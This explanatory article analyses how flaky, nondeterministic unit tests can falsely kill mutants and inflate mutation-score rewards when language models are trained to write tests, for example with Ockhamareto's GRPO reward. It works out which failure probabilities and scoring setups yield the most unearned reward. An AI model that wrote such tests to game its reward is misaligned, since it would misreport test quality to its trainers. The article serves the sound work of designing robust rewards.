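# Flaky and Nondeterministic Tests as a Loophole in Rewards for Test Generation

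## What is a flaky test, and how is a test generator rewarded?

A flaky test is a test that passes on some runs and fails on others although the code under test has not changed. Programmers know such tests mainly as a nuisance, because somebody has to look for a bug even when the failure means nothing. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Google, where flaky failures broke 3.5% of the runs of the company's automatic build-and-test pipeline.

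Flakiness may do a different kind of harm when language models are trained to write tests. Researchers train these models by running the tests they write and scoring the results. In many schemes, the score rises when a test fails on a copy of the program that contains a planted bug. A test that fails by chance can also fail on that copy and get the same score. Rewarding such failures could teach a model to write flaky tests. No published experiment appears to have shown a model learning to do this, and the concern rests on arithmetic and on measurements of related effects.

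### A test that fails half the time

A unit test is a short program that calls one function with a chosen input and checks what comes back. The check itself is an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail if some condition is false. Here is a small Python function that returns the distinct words of a text, with a test that a language model might plausibly write for it:

```python
def distinct_words(text):
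    return list(set(text.split()))

def test_distinct_words():
    assert distinct_words("red blue red") == ["red", "blue"]
```

The function splits the text at whitespace, puts the words into a set (a collection that holds each item only once) and turns the set into a list. The test asserts that the function returns `["red", "blue"]` for the text `"red blue red"`.

Grading a generated test requires a reference implementation, which is a version of the code that is assumed to be correct. The function above will serve as one. Many grading schemes also apply a reference check, a rule that a generated test must pass on the reference implementation to receive any reward. The rationale is that if the code is right and the test fails, the test must be wrong.

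This test is wrong, but it does not always fail. The Python documentation describes a set as an unordered collection that does not record element position or order of insertion. In practice, the order depends on hash values, which are numbers Python computes from the items to store and find them quickly. Edge (2022), in *Python and hashing None*, explains that strings used to have the same hash values on every run, so attackers could severely slow a web server by choosing inputs with colliding hashes. Python's developers responded by having the interpreter pick a random seed when it starts and use it to compute string hashes. According to the Python documentation's *Command line and environment*, the hashes stay constant within one process (a single run of the interpreter) but are unpredictable from one process to the next.

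So the function can return red, blue in one process and blue, red in another. Both orders are equally likely across seeds, so the test should fail in roughly half of all processes. Repeating the test inside a single process won't reveal the flakiness, because the same set, built in the same way from the same hashes, comes out in the same order every time.

*PYTHONHASHSEED and Testing* (2018) describes a real case of tests that passed on some runs and failed on others. The tests kept passing when rerun with the hash seed from a passing run, and kept failing when rerun with the seed from a failing run. The results varied because the program went through a dictionary of text patterns in an order that depended on the seed. Python has since given dictionaries a fixed order, but sets still have none.

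A sound test of the same function would ignore the order, for instance by sorting the result before comparing it with blue, red. It would pass in every process.

### The formal definition

To call a test flaky, somebody has to run it more than once. Berndt and colleagues write the results of *n* runs on the same state of the code as r₁, …, rₙ, where a pass counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The test is flaky if

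0 < r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ < n,

in words, if it passed at least once and failed at least once. Crashes and timeouts count as failures. Runs that the test framework skipped, say because the test needs a different operating system, do not count at all.

A test that fails on every run is broken under this definition, not flaky. The definition also depends on which runs were made. A test that would fail once in a thousand runs will usually look stable over ten, and a single run can never reveal flakiness because it can't include both a pass and a failure. A second quantity, the failure probability *p*, does not depend on the number of runs. It is the chance that a flaky test fails on one run of correct code. For the test of the distinct words, *p* is about one half if each run starts a new process.

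*FlakiMe* (Cordy and Papadakis, 2019) treats flakiness as a property of the test and the system under test together, which the example supports. The function is allowed to return its words in any order, and the test would be harmless if the function happened to keep the original order, so the chance failure depends on both. Other combinations of test and system fail by chance because of timing, unseeded random numbers or files left behind by an earlier run.

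### Coverage, mutants and kills

There are two common ways of putting a number on a test suite, which is simply a collection of tests for the same code.

Coverage is the share of the program's lines or branches that the suite executes. A branch is one of the paths execution can take at a decision. An "if" statement has two, and a test in which the condition is always true executes the "if" line but only one of its branches. Coverage is easy to measure, but a suite can reach high coverage without checking anything. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assertion that a function's result "is not None", where None is Python's word for an absent value. In the distinct-words example, a test with that assertion executes the function's only line and so reaches full coverage, but it would also pass if the function returned the number seven.

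Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes many copies of the reference implementation, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, such as a minus in place of a plus, a different constant, or a loop that continues where it should stop. A test kills a mutant when it passes on the reference implementation and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the mutation score tracked the detection of real faults more closely than coverage did.

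One mutant of the word function leaves out the set and returns red, blue, red. Both the sound test and the flaky test fail on it, as they should. A second mutant splits the text only at single spaces, so two words separated by a line break come out as one. This is a real fault, but "red blue red" has no line break, so the sound test passes and the mutant survives until someone writes a test with an input that exposes the fault. A third mutant passes None to the split function, which is already the default in Python, so it behaves exactly like the original. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and no sound test can kill it.

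Mutants often survive even in code with many tests, and a test generator can earn reward for each survivor it kills. Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, planted more than 15,000 mutants in Facebook's code over two months, and more than half survived the company's tests. They had modelled the mutants on real programming errors, which made them harder to kill than the usual kind.

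### What a kill takes for granted

A test kills a mutant when it passes on the reference implementation and fails on the mutant. The planted fault is the only difference between the two programs, so it is taken to have caused the failure. This inference holds only if the code alone determines the test's result. When the result also depends on the hash seed, the clock or the load on the machine, the two runs differ in more than the planted fault.

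If the scoring program starts a new process for every run, the flaky test may pass on the reference implementation because red happens to come first, then fail on the mutant that splits only at single spaces because blue comes first. The scoring program then records a kill, even though the planted fault did not cause the failure. The same test would have failed on the reference implementation under that seed. This is called a false kill, and it can also happen with the equivalent mutant, which by definition has no fault to detect.

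Cordy and Papadakis picture the results of mutation testing as a grid, with a row for each test, a column for each mutant, and each cell marked killed or survived. If the tests are deterministic, the tests and mutants determine every cell. Flaky failures flip some cells from survived to killed, each with probability *p*, the test's probability of failing by chance. The total reward this adds over a suite depends on *p* and on how the reward scheme counts kills.

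### One reward computation, step by step

Ockhamareto, the training method of Huang and colleagues, is a convenient example because they describe its reward in full. The model reads a function's name, signature, description and reference implementation, then writes a complete test suite in one go. It does this eight times for each function, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the suites differ.

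Each suite then goes into a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. There it runs on the reference implementation, and the share of its tests that pass is its correctness. It also runs against the mutants, which a tool called cosmic-ray has prepared in advance and which stay the same for every suite written for that function. This gives the mutation score. The two numbers combine into one:

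q = 0.2 × correctness + 0.8 × mutation score.

A suite that fails to run at all gets zero. The formula gives no weight to coverage, because Huang and colleagues think rewarding it encourages assertions like "is not None".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suite has five tests, four of which pass on the reference implementation, and kills 30 of 100 mutants. Its score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. Each additional mutant recorded as killed adds 0.008, whatever the reason.

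Whether 0.40 is good depends on the other seven suites. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the training method that turns the scores into changes in the model. In the simplified form that Huang and colleagues print, it subtracts the group's average from each suite's reward, and the difference is the suite's advantage:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K) / K,

where *K* is the size of the group, here eight. If the eight suites average 0.32, the suite with 0.40 has an advantage of +0.08, and one that failed to run has −0.32. Training then adjusts the model so that text with a positive advantage becomes more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its starting state. GRPO thus reinforces a suite for beating its siblings, and a modest score will do if the siblings did worse.

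Plain GRPO gives every part of a suite the same advantage, including tests that contributed nothing. Ockhamareto adds a bonus for suites that no other suite in the group beats on both quality and brevity. It also gives each test separate credit for the mutants it was the first to kill. In an example by Huang and colleagues, three passing tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. The text of the first test receives an extra +0.13, and the texts of the other two receive −0.06 and −0.07. This credit goes directly to the test that recorded the kill, which is efficient when the kill is real but rewards the flaky test itself when the kill is false.

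The full training run had 240 steps, each with 32 functions and eight suites per function, or 61,440 suites in all. Training with this reward raised a four-billion-parameter model's mutation score from 14.5% to 49.9% on a benchmark of Python library functions held out from the training data. Computing the reward, which involves running the tests and scoring the mutants, took about 60% of the training time.

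Designers therefore have a reason to skip unnecessary runs. *MIST-RL* (2026) describes another reward built on mutants, for a model that writes its tests one after another. Each new test runs only against mutants that no earlier test has killed, which saves considerable time late in a suite, when most of the easy mutants are gone. It also means that a recorded kill stands even if it is false, because no later test in that suite runs against the mutant again.

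### Filtering

The same kind of score can also be used without training. In filtering, a model writes many candidate tests, a program runs them all, and the developers keep the ones that pass certain checks or score best. The checks may include repeated runs. Berndt and colleagues describe a system at Meta that ran each generated test five times to remove flaky ones before a developer saw them.

Filtering does not change the model. If a flaky test passes the filter by luck, one bad test enters the collection, but the next batch of candidates will contain flaky tests at the same rate as before. GRPO updates the model, so a lucky score would make similar tests slightly more likely in later batches, where they could score well by luck again. Filtering can have a similar effect when developers train a model on the tests that passed, because the model is then trained to imitate any flaky tests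 among them.

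## Why do generated tests pass on one run and fail on another, and how often?

A changing hash seed makes the distinct-words test flaky, but many other things can change between two runs of the same code. Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, compiled a list of causes that later researchers have used and extended. They searched the version histories of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects for changes whose descriptions contained "intermit" or "flak". They read 201 changes that seemed to repair a flaky test and identified the cause in 161 of them.

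In 74 cases the test did not wait properly for something running in the background. In 32, threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) interfered with each other, and in 19 the result depended on which other tests had run before. The other causes were the network, the clock, files, random numbers, floating-point arithmetic, unordered collections, and resources that were not released, such as database connections. These counts include only flaky tests that developers fixed, not those they put up with or never understood.

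*Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests?* (Gruber, Scharnböck and colleagues, 2024) lists the causes that have been added since. Developers at Mozilla contributed four: assertions that accept too narrow a range of values, time limits on a single test, time limits on a whole suite, and differences between platforms. A study of Python projects added faults in the execution environment, such as missing permissions. Gruber and colleagues added code whose speed varies and tests that cause their own next run to fail.

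Whether a failure comes from chance or from changed state also matters for grading tests. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) attributes a test's flakiness to non-determinism if the probability of each outcome stays roughly the same from run to run. Otherwise, something in the program or its surroundings changes between runs. The failure probability *p* suits tests of the first kind. A test that depends on changed state may have no useful *p*, because it passes or fails with certainty once its starting state is fixed.

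### Timing

Suppose that `start_count` counts the distinct words of a text in a background thread and returns at once, before the count is ready:

```python
def test_background_count():
    job = start_count("red blue red")
    time.sleep(0.1)
    assert job.result == 2
```

A test that pauses for a tenth of a second and passes if a thread has finished by then will nearly always pass on an idle machine, but may fail on a busy one. Luo and colleagues call this an asynchronous wait. One of their examples paused for two seconds so that a server could respond, and failed whenever the server took longer. The developers fixed it with a call that waits until the server responds. Lengthening the pause would only have made the failure rarer. None of the 20 repairs that added or lengthened a pause removed the flakiness completely.

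A tight time limit has a similar effect. If a test requires a function to finish within 50 milliseconds, other programs running on the same machine can slow the function enough to make the test fail.

Tests that read the clock can fail even on an idle machine. Here `make_report` stamps a report with the current time in whole seconds:

```python
def test_report_time():
    report = make_report()
    assert report.created == int(time.time())
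```

The test reads the clock twice, once inside `make_report` and once in the assertion. If the two readings are 20 milliseconds apart, a new second begins between them in about 2% of runs, so *p* is about 0.02. Most people who run this test a few times will see it pass every time.

Threads can also make the program itself behave differently from run to run. Luo and colleagues describe a program that looped over a table of settings while other threads could change it, which sometimes raised an error and made several tests fail. The failures correctly revealed a bug in the program. About a quarter of the repairs in the study changed the program under test, and 94% of those fixed a real bug. A reference implementation can contain such a bug too, and a test that catches it only occasionally will look just like a badly written one.

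### Randomness

A test can also fail because the program draws random numbers. Suppose that `shuffled` returns a list in random order:

```python
def test_shuffled_changes_order():
    words = ["red", "blue", "green"]
    assert shuffled(words) != words
```

Three words have six possible orders, and one of them is the original, so *p* is one in six. Setting the random number generator's seed before the call would give the same order on every run, so the test would always pass or always fail.

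Some generated tests are flaky for a related reason. EvoSuite (for Java) and Pynguin (for Python) generate tests by search, without a language model. They try many sequences of calls, favour those that execute more of the code, and turn values they observe into assertions. Gruber and colleagues show an EvoSuite test that draws a number from a bell-shaped distribution and asserts that it is within 0.01 of 0.8241080392646101. If the distribution is the standard normal, the test passes in about 0.6% of runs. Such a test is flaky by definition, but it will rarely pass a reference check.

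A language model usually writes down a test's expected value without running anything. Berndt and colleagues, who studied tests for database systems, give an example that both of their models produced. The test fills a table with 10,000 random numbers between −500 and 500 and computes their median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. The test expects 250, which is correct for numbers spread evenly over the range, but a random sample only comes close to it, so the test sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

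### The order of results and the order of tests

The test of the distinct words relies on an order that a Python set does not guarantee. Database queries invite the same mistake:

```sql
SELECT word FROM words;
```

A SQL database query can return rows in any order unless it has an ORDER BY clause. A test whose expected output is red and then blue fails whenever the database returns blue first.

An order-dependent test has a different problem. The order of its data may be perfectly stable, but its result depends on which other tests ran before it. The following three tests share one dictionary:

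```python
cache = {}

def test_starts_empty():
    assert cache == {}

def test_store():
    cache["colour"] = "red"
    assert len(cache) == 1

def test_lookup():
    assert cache["colour"] == "red"
```

In the order shown, all three tests pass. If `test_store` runs first, `test_starts_empty` fails because the dictionary already holds an entry. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) uses the established names for these roles. `test_starts_empty` is a victim, meaning it passes alone but fails after another test, and `test_store` is its polluter. `test_lookup` is brittle, meaning it fails alone and passes only after another test has set up the state it needs.

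Each test in this example gives the same result every time the suite runs in a given order, and a scoring program that always runs the whole suite in the order shown will never record a failure. Failures appear when the program shuffles the tests, runs them in parallel, or runs one of them by itself.

### The environment

Some tests depend on things outside the program altogether:

```python
def test_exchange_rate():
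    assert fetch_rate("EUR", "USD") > 0
```

If `fetch_rate` requests the current exchange rate from a server, the test fails whenever the server or the connection is down. In a sandbox without network access, it fails on every run, so it is broken there rather than flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), which concerns tests that send requests to a running web service, notes that network calls and databases may add sources of flakiness that are uncommon in unit tests.

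Tests that use files can fail when the disk is full, when permissions differ, or when one part of a program tries to open a file that another part has not yet closed. Machine load makes the timing failures described above more likely, so the same test can have a different *p* on a developer's laptop than on a server running hundreds of other tests.

### Tests that spoil their own second run

Non-idempotent tests depend on state that they themselves have changed. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Preempting Flaky Tests via Non-Idempotent-Outcome Tests*, define them as tests that pass on the first run and fail on the second when both runs take place in the same environment. Here is one, for a function that saves words to a file:

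```python
def test_save_words():
    assert not os.path.exists("words.txt")
    save_words(["red", "blue"], "words.txt")
    assert os.path.exists("words.txt")
```

On the first run, the file does not exist yet. The function creates it, both assertions hold, and the test passes, but the file stays on the disk. The first assertion then fails on every later run until somebody deletes the file. Deleting it at the end of the test would solve the problem.

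The leftover state can also be in memory. In Activiti, a Java program for managing business processes, one test made a command fail on purpose and checked that the program tried it four times. A shared counter recorded the attempts, and nothing reset it between runs. The test passed on the first run, when the counter reached four, and failed on the second, when it reached eight.

Whether repeated runs expose such a test depends on what the runs share. A variable in memory disappears when the process ends. A file remains after the process ends, but the next run won't see it if each run gets a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files). A row in a database outside the container can remain even then. Over 30 runs, `test_save_words` passes every time if each run gets a fresh container, but if all the runs share one container, it passes once and then fails 29 times.

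Mutation testing runs the same test repeatedly on slightly different programs. Suppose a scoring program runs `test_save_words` on the reference implementation and then, without deleting the file, on a mutant. The test passes and then fails, so the scoring program records a kill. Unlike a false kill that depends on *p*, this one happens every time the two runs occur in that order without the file being deleted.

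Non-idempotent tests are related to order-dependent ones because each is its own polluter and victim. They can go unnoticed in a normal run of the suite, which executes each test only once. Wei and colleagues found 223 non-idempotent tests in 34 of 127 Java test suites, and 195 of them neither polluted another test in their suite nor were victims of one. The team also found 138 such tests in 90 of 1,006 Python projects. The Java suites came from projects in which earlier studies had found flaky tests, so the share among ordinary Java projects may be lower.

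Gruber and colleagues use the same category for the reverse pattern, in which a test fails first and passes afterwards. Pynguin produced one such test, apparently because it ran a file-creating call several times while generating the test. After the first call, the file already existed, so the call raised an error, and Pynguin recorded that error as the expected behaviour. In a fresh container the file does not exist, so the call succeeds and the test fails because it expects an error. Every later run in that container passes because the file now exists.

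### How often search-based tools write flaky tests

Gruber and colleagues made the largest count of flaky generated tests. They collected 1,902 Java projects and 4,454 Python projects and generated tests for them with EvoSuite and Pynguin. They ran the generated tests and the developers' own tests 200 times each, 100 times in a fixed order and 100 times in random orders. They counted a test as order-dependent if it failed only in some of the random orders.

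| Tests | Number of tests | Flaky even in a fixed order | Flaky only in random orders | All flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, written by developers | 163,305 | 0.43% | 0.51% | 0.94% |
| Java, generated by EvoSuite | 264,000 | 0.22% | 1.23% | 1.45% |
| Python, written by developers | 303,711 | 0.06% | 0.57% | 0.63% |
| Python, generated by Pynguin | 138,627 | 0.06% | 0.67% | 0.73% |

The EvoSuite row covers tests generated with EvoSuite's measures against flakiness turned off. With its default settings, the total was 0.41%. Pynguin runs each new test twice and drops assertions that fail the second time, so its figures already reflect some light filtering.

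Gruber and colleagues conclude that flakiness is at least as common in generated tests as in developers' tests. Their totals support this, but the excess comes entirely from order-dependent tests. When tests ran in a fixed order, EvoSuite's were flaky about half as often as Java developers' tests, and in Python there was no difference. The number of flaky tests in a scoring program's runs will therefore depend a good deal on whether it always runs all the tests in the same order.

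Only about a fifth of the Python projects with flaky generated tests also had flaky developer-written tests, and the share in Java was slightly lower. The absence of flaky developer-written tests in a project is therefore weak evidence that generated tests won't be flaky there.

To find the causes, four of the researchers read 481 tests that were flaky even when run in a fixed order. Randomness accounted for 20% of the flaky EvoSuite tests and 23% of the flaky Pynguin tests. Another 12% of EvoSuite's and 19% of Pynguin's relied on an order that isn't guaranteed or on other behaviour that the program doesn't specify. A further 20% of EvoSuite's flaky tests sometimes exceeded its limit of four seconds per test. Among Pynguin's flaky tests, 10% were non-idempotent, meaning that running them once could change the result of running them again.

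Network access caused 21% of developers' flaky tests in Java and 30% in Python, compared with roughly 12% of those from each of the two tools. Improper waiting for background work caused 21% of developers' flaky Java tests but only 4% of EvoSuite's. This is probably because developers write more tests that start servers or background jobs, while the tools mostly call one function after another.

These percentages are approximate. Before dividing up the work, the four researchers independently classified the same 50 tests by cause. Their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion. Only one person classified most of the remaining tests.

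### How often language models write flaky tests

We can't infer much about language models from EvoSuite and Pynguin, because language models don't usually run the code before writing the expected result. Berndt and colleagues measured the flakiness of tests that the language models GPT-4o and Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 wrote for four database systems. The models wrote C++ unit tests for SAP HANA, a large closed-source commercial system, and for the open-source MySQL. They wrote SQL tests for SQLite and DuckDB, which are smaller open-source systems.

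Following a procedure Meta had used, the researchers gave each model an existing test file and asked it to write an extended version with tests for additional corner cases. They added the new tests to the file, compiled it where necessary, and ran the tests 30 times. They also ran the existing tests 30 times for comparison.

| System | Existing tests | GPT-4o's passing tests | Mistral's passing tests |
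|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 flaky (0.07%) | 5 of 1,678 (0.30%) | 6 of 1,773 (0.34%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 1 of 550 (0.18%) | 4 of 560 (0.71%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 (0.003%) | 6 of 52,276 (0.01%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 (0.07%) | 47 of 100,794 (0.05%) |

The rates for existing tests are shares of all existing tests, but those for generated tests are shares of only the ones that passed. Between 35% and 46% of the generated C++ tests did not pass. Including them lowers Mistral's rate on MySQL from 0.71% to 0.46%, below the 0.61% for existing tests. On SAP HANA, both models' rates are still more than twice the rate for existing tests. For reward, the share among passing tests is more useful, since a reference check would discard the tests that fail.

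The 0.61% flakiness rate for MySQL's existing tests may also depend on how the tests were rerun. All 13 flaky tests were non-idempotent, and the one that Berndt and colleagues print fails because some variables keep their values from the previous run. Those variables last only as long as the process, so the repeated runs of that test must have shared one. If each run had started a new process, the test would have passed all 30 times, and MySQL's existing suite might have shown little or no flakiness.

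Caution is also needed because several cells of the table rest on fewer than ten flaky tests. In the repairs that Luo and colleagues studied, 126 of the 161 tests had been flaky since they were first written, so an older suite has probably lost some of its flaky tests, whereas the generated tests were brand new. For SQL, Berndt and colleagues counted a test once for every database configuration it ran on, so one badly written test can count as several. All of these rates are probably too low, because 30 runs will often miss a test that rarely fails.

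The setup also hid most order-dependent tests, because the C++ tests ran one by one in isolation and the SQL tests always ran in file order. The rates are therefore more comparable to the fixed-order column for EvoSuite and Pynguin (0.22% and 0.06% of generated tests) than to the totals.

These rates are all below 1%, but training produces many tests. Ockhamareto's full training run consisted of 61,440 suites. If each suite contained five tests and 0.07% to 0.3% of them were flaky, the run would include roughly 200 to 900 flaky tests, before any increase caused by the reward. The true number could be quite different because Ockhamareto trained on Python library functions, not databases.

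Of the 115 flaky tests, 72 (63%) relied on an order that the system does not guarantee, and all 72 were SQL tests for DuckDB. In one of them, GPT-4o combined the results of two queries with an operation that removes duplicates and may reorder the rows, then listed the expected rows in a fixed order without adding an ORDER BY clause. Twelve flaky tests were non-idempotent, nine involved threads, five involved files, and four involved random numbers. Only 26 of the flaky tests came from outside DuckDB, so the large share that relied on an unguaranteed order may reflect SQL tests for DuckDB more than language models in general.

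Berndt and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to generate the DuckDB tests again for the affected files. Of the 42 flaky tests, 37 reappeared in the first repetition and 40 in the second. The researchers had set the models to choose the most probable continuation at each step, which makes similar output likely. Even so, the result suggests that these flaky tests were the model's most likely answer to the prompt rather than a rare error. Training methods such as GRPO sample with more randomness, and no one knows how that would change the rate.

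### Copying flakiness from examples

Nine of the twelve non-idempotent tests were for one file of SAP HANA. The existing tests in that file called a function that increases a counter and never resets it. Both models used this function in their new tests and so reproduced the fault.

To see how easily this happens, Berndt and colleagues made every existing C++ test flaky by ending it with an assertion that fails at random half the time. They then gave the altered files to the models with the same instruction as before.

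| Model and system | New tests containing the planted assertion | Flaky tests among passing ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SAP HANA | 69% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, MySQL | 42% | 41% |
| Mistral, SAP HANA | 78% | 72% |
| Mistral, MySQL | 58% | 45% |

With unaltered files, fewer than 1% of the passing C++ tests had been flaky. Repeating the experiment twice with GPT-4o gave nearly the same shares. The new tests in a file mostly either all contained the copied assertion or all lacked it. GPT-4o's flaky tests for SAP HANA came from 344 files, and only one of them also contained new tests without the assertion.

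Both models copied more often for SAP HANA than for MySQL. Berndt and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on the examples when a program's code was not in their training data, and SAP HANA's code could not have been because it is closed source. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not show whether training data explains the gap.

The experiment shows that flakiness can spread from a model's context to the tests it writes, even when the flaky part is unrelated to the task. It was an extreme case because every example contained the flaky assertion, and a model asked to extend a file can be expected to repeat a pattern that appears throughout it. In SAP HANA's real test files, only about one existing test in 1,500 was flaky.

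The experiment did not test learning from reward, because the models received no score and their weights did not change. The models copied the assertion without being rewarded for it, so flaky tests alone are not evidence that a model has learned to exploit a reward.

Copying could still matter during training. Ockhamareto's prompt contains no example tests, so the model can't copy flakiness from them, as it could in the setting Berndt and colleagues studied. But a language model's output also depends on what it has already written, so a flaky first test might make later tests in the suite more likely to be flaky. The all-or-nothing pattern is consistent with this, although nobody seems to have tested it directly.

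### Newer models

All of these generators are old by 2026 standards. Gruber and colleagues used versions of EvoSuite and Pynguin from 2022 or earlier, and GPT-4o and Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 date from 2024. A search of preprints found no study that measured the flaky rate of a 2025 or 2026 model by running its tests repeatedly. Newer models may write fewer flaky tests because they encode more information about the systems they test, or they may write more because their tests are more ambitious and use servers, files and threads.

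The closest recent evidence comes from reading test code without running it. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 files from code changes submitted by AI agents with 24,941 files from changes submitted by people. A program searched the Python tests for calls that often go with flakiness, such as fixed pauses, random numbers, clock readings, file access and network connections. It found an average of 0.44 such calls per file from agents and 0.30 per file from people. Agents used random numbers, clock readings and file access more than people did, but fixed pauses slightly less.

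Neither number measures how often tests are flaky, because a test can open a file or pause for a second and still pass on every run. Jhanglani and colleagues describe a second stage that would run 1,000 suspicious tests from each group 100 times, but they report no results from it. The two groups of files may also not be comparable. The program recognised assertions in 16% of the agents' files and only 7% of the human ones, so the agents' files may simply have contained more test code that could include suspicious calls.

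Searching the code also misses flaky tests that contain no suspicious call. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) describes a manual check of 50 flaky Java tests. In some of them, the flakiness was not apparent from the test code. The test of the distinct words has the same problem, because the set appears only in the function under test.

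## How does a flaky test earn reward it has not deserved?

A flaky test can pass on the reference implementation and then fail on a mutant by chance. How often this happens depends mainly on the test's failure probability *p*. The formulas below follow from the definition of a kill and a few assumptions about how a scoring program runs the tests, and are not based on measurements.

### A test that detects nothing

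Suppose a test can't detect any of the planted faults and fails each run independently with probability *p*. The scoring program runs it once on the reference implementation and, if it passes, once on each mutant.

The test passes the reference check with probability 1 − p. If it fails, the program drops it and it earns nothing. If it passes, it then fails on any given mutant with probability *p*, and the program records each of these failures as a kill. The expected share of mutants it kills is therefore

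(1 − p) × p = p(1 − p).

All of these kills are false, because the test detects nothing. The product is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A test that rarely fails usually passes the reference check but kills few mutants, and a test that nearly always fails rarely passes the check.

The test that compares a report's time stamp with the clock has a *p* of about 0.02, so on average it would falsely kill 2% of the mutants it can't detect. The test that expects a shuffled list to change its order has a *p* of one in six and would falsely kill 14%. The test of the distinct words would falsely kill 25%, which is the maximum.

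Reward varies widely around these averages from one attempt to the next. With *p* = 0.9, a test earns nothing 90% of the time, but otherwise kills about 90% of the mutants. Developers who generate several tests and keep only the best will therefore favour tests that fail more often than they pass. With eight such tests and many mutants, the best score averages about *p*(1 − *p*⁸), which peaks at 0.68 when *p* is about 0.76.

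### A test that detects something

The distinct-words test detects one of its three mutants, the one that leaves out the set. It can't detect the equivalent mutant or the one that splits only at single spaces.

A sound test of the same function with the same input always kills one of the three mutants, for a score of 1/3. The flaky test fails the reference check half the time and scores zero. When it passes, it always kills the mutant without the set and kills each of the other two with probability 1/2, for an average of two kills out of three. Its expected score is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as the sound test's.

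That tie is a coincidence of the numbers. In general, if a test truly detects a share *s* of the mutants, its expected score is

(1 − p) × (s + (1 − s)p).

This is higher than *s*, the score of a sound test that detects the same faults, whenever *s* is below (1 − p)/(2 − p). The threshold is 1/3 for *p* = 0.5 and close to 1/2 for very small *p*. Flakiness therefore lowers a strong test's reward on average, because the test loses all its real kills when it fails the reference check, but it can raise the reward of a weak test, which has few real kills to lose.

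This assumes that the scoring program starts a new process for every run. If the reference implementation and the mutants all run in one process, they share a hash seed, so the distinct-words test can't pass on the reference implementation and then fail on a mutant it doesn't detect. If only the mutants share a process, the average score stays the same, but the test kills either all the undetected mutants or none.

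### A suite of flaky tests

A suite kills a mutant if any one of its tests does, so each flaky test raises the chance of a false kill. Suppose a suite has *n* tests that detect no faults, and each fails independently with probability *p* on every run. The scoring program runs each test once on the reference implementation and drops those that fail.

Any one test kills a given mutant with probability p(1 − p), and so leaves it alive with probability 1 − p(1 − p). The mutant survives the whole suite only if all *n* tests leave it alive. The expected false mutation score is therefore

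1 − (1 − p(1 − p))ⁿ.

With ten tests and p = 0.3, each test kills a given mutant with probability 0.21. The chance that none of the ten kills it is 0.79¹⁰, or about 0.095, so the suite scores about 0.905 without detecting anything. On average, three of the ten tests fail the reference check, and the remaining seven still kill about nine mutants in ten.

| Failure probability *p* | 1 test | 5 tests | 10 tests | 30 tests |
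|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 22% | 39% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 69% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A stricter scoring program might reject the whole suite if a single test fails on the reference implementation. The suite then behaves like one test that passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and its expected false score is

(1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ),

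which can't exceed 0.25 however many tests there are. For ten tests with p = 0.3, it drops from 0.905 to 0.027. Under this rule, ten flaky tests earn the most when *p* is only about 0.07.

Both formulas assume that the tests fail independently, but real flaky tests often don't. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) describes flaky tests that frequently fail in the same run because they share a root cause. In the extreme case, ten tests all fail whenever the same server is slow. They pass or fail the reference check together and kill the same mutants, so they score no more than one test would, which is 0.21 for p = 0.3. To reach the scores in the table, a model would need tests that fail for different reasons, or at least at different times. Ten tests of the distinct words, each with a different text, would come close, because each pair of words has its own order under a given hash seed.

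### When the mutant runs differ from the reference run

The limit of 0.25 for a single test also assumes that *p* is the same on the reference implementation and on the mutants. If the test fails with probability p₁ during the reference check and p₂ on the mutants, its expected false score is

(1 − p₁) × p₂.

Suppose a scoring program checks a test on an idle machine and then runs hundreds of mutants in parallel. A test that pauses for a tenth of a second and then asserts that a background thread has finished might fail 1% of the time during the check and 30% of the time under load. It would falsely kill about 30% of the mutants, which is more than would be possible if its failure rate *p* were the same in both runs.

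Non-idempotent tests are the extreme case. `test_save_words` leaves `words.txt` behind, so if every run uses the same container, p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1, and the test kills every mutant. This result is deterministic, so the test earns the same full score each time the scoring program repeats the procedure from a clean start.

If each run starts in a fresh container, the test gets no false kills. If several suites from the same group run in sequence in one container, the first to create `words.txt` can also make the others fail their reference checks, so the leftover file raises the first suite's reward and lowers the others'.

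Mutants can share state in PIT, a widely used tool that plants and runs mutants for Java. *Mitigating the Effects of Flaky Tests on Mutation Testing* (Shi, Bell and Marinov, 2019) reports that PIT runs all the mutants of one class in the same process by default. A test that leaves a changed counter in memory could therefore pass on the first mutant in that process and fail on all the others.

A mutant's planted fault may corrupt a shared variable, so the tests that run on the next mutant in the same process start from the corrupted value. Shi and colleagues call this a mutant-order dependency. It can make a test fail on a mutant whose own fault it doesn't detect, even if the test is stable on correct code.

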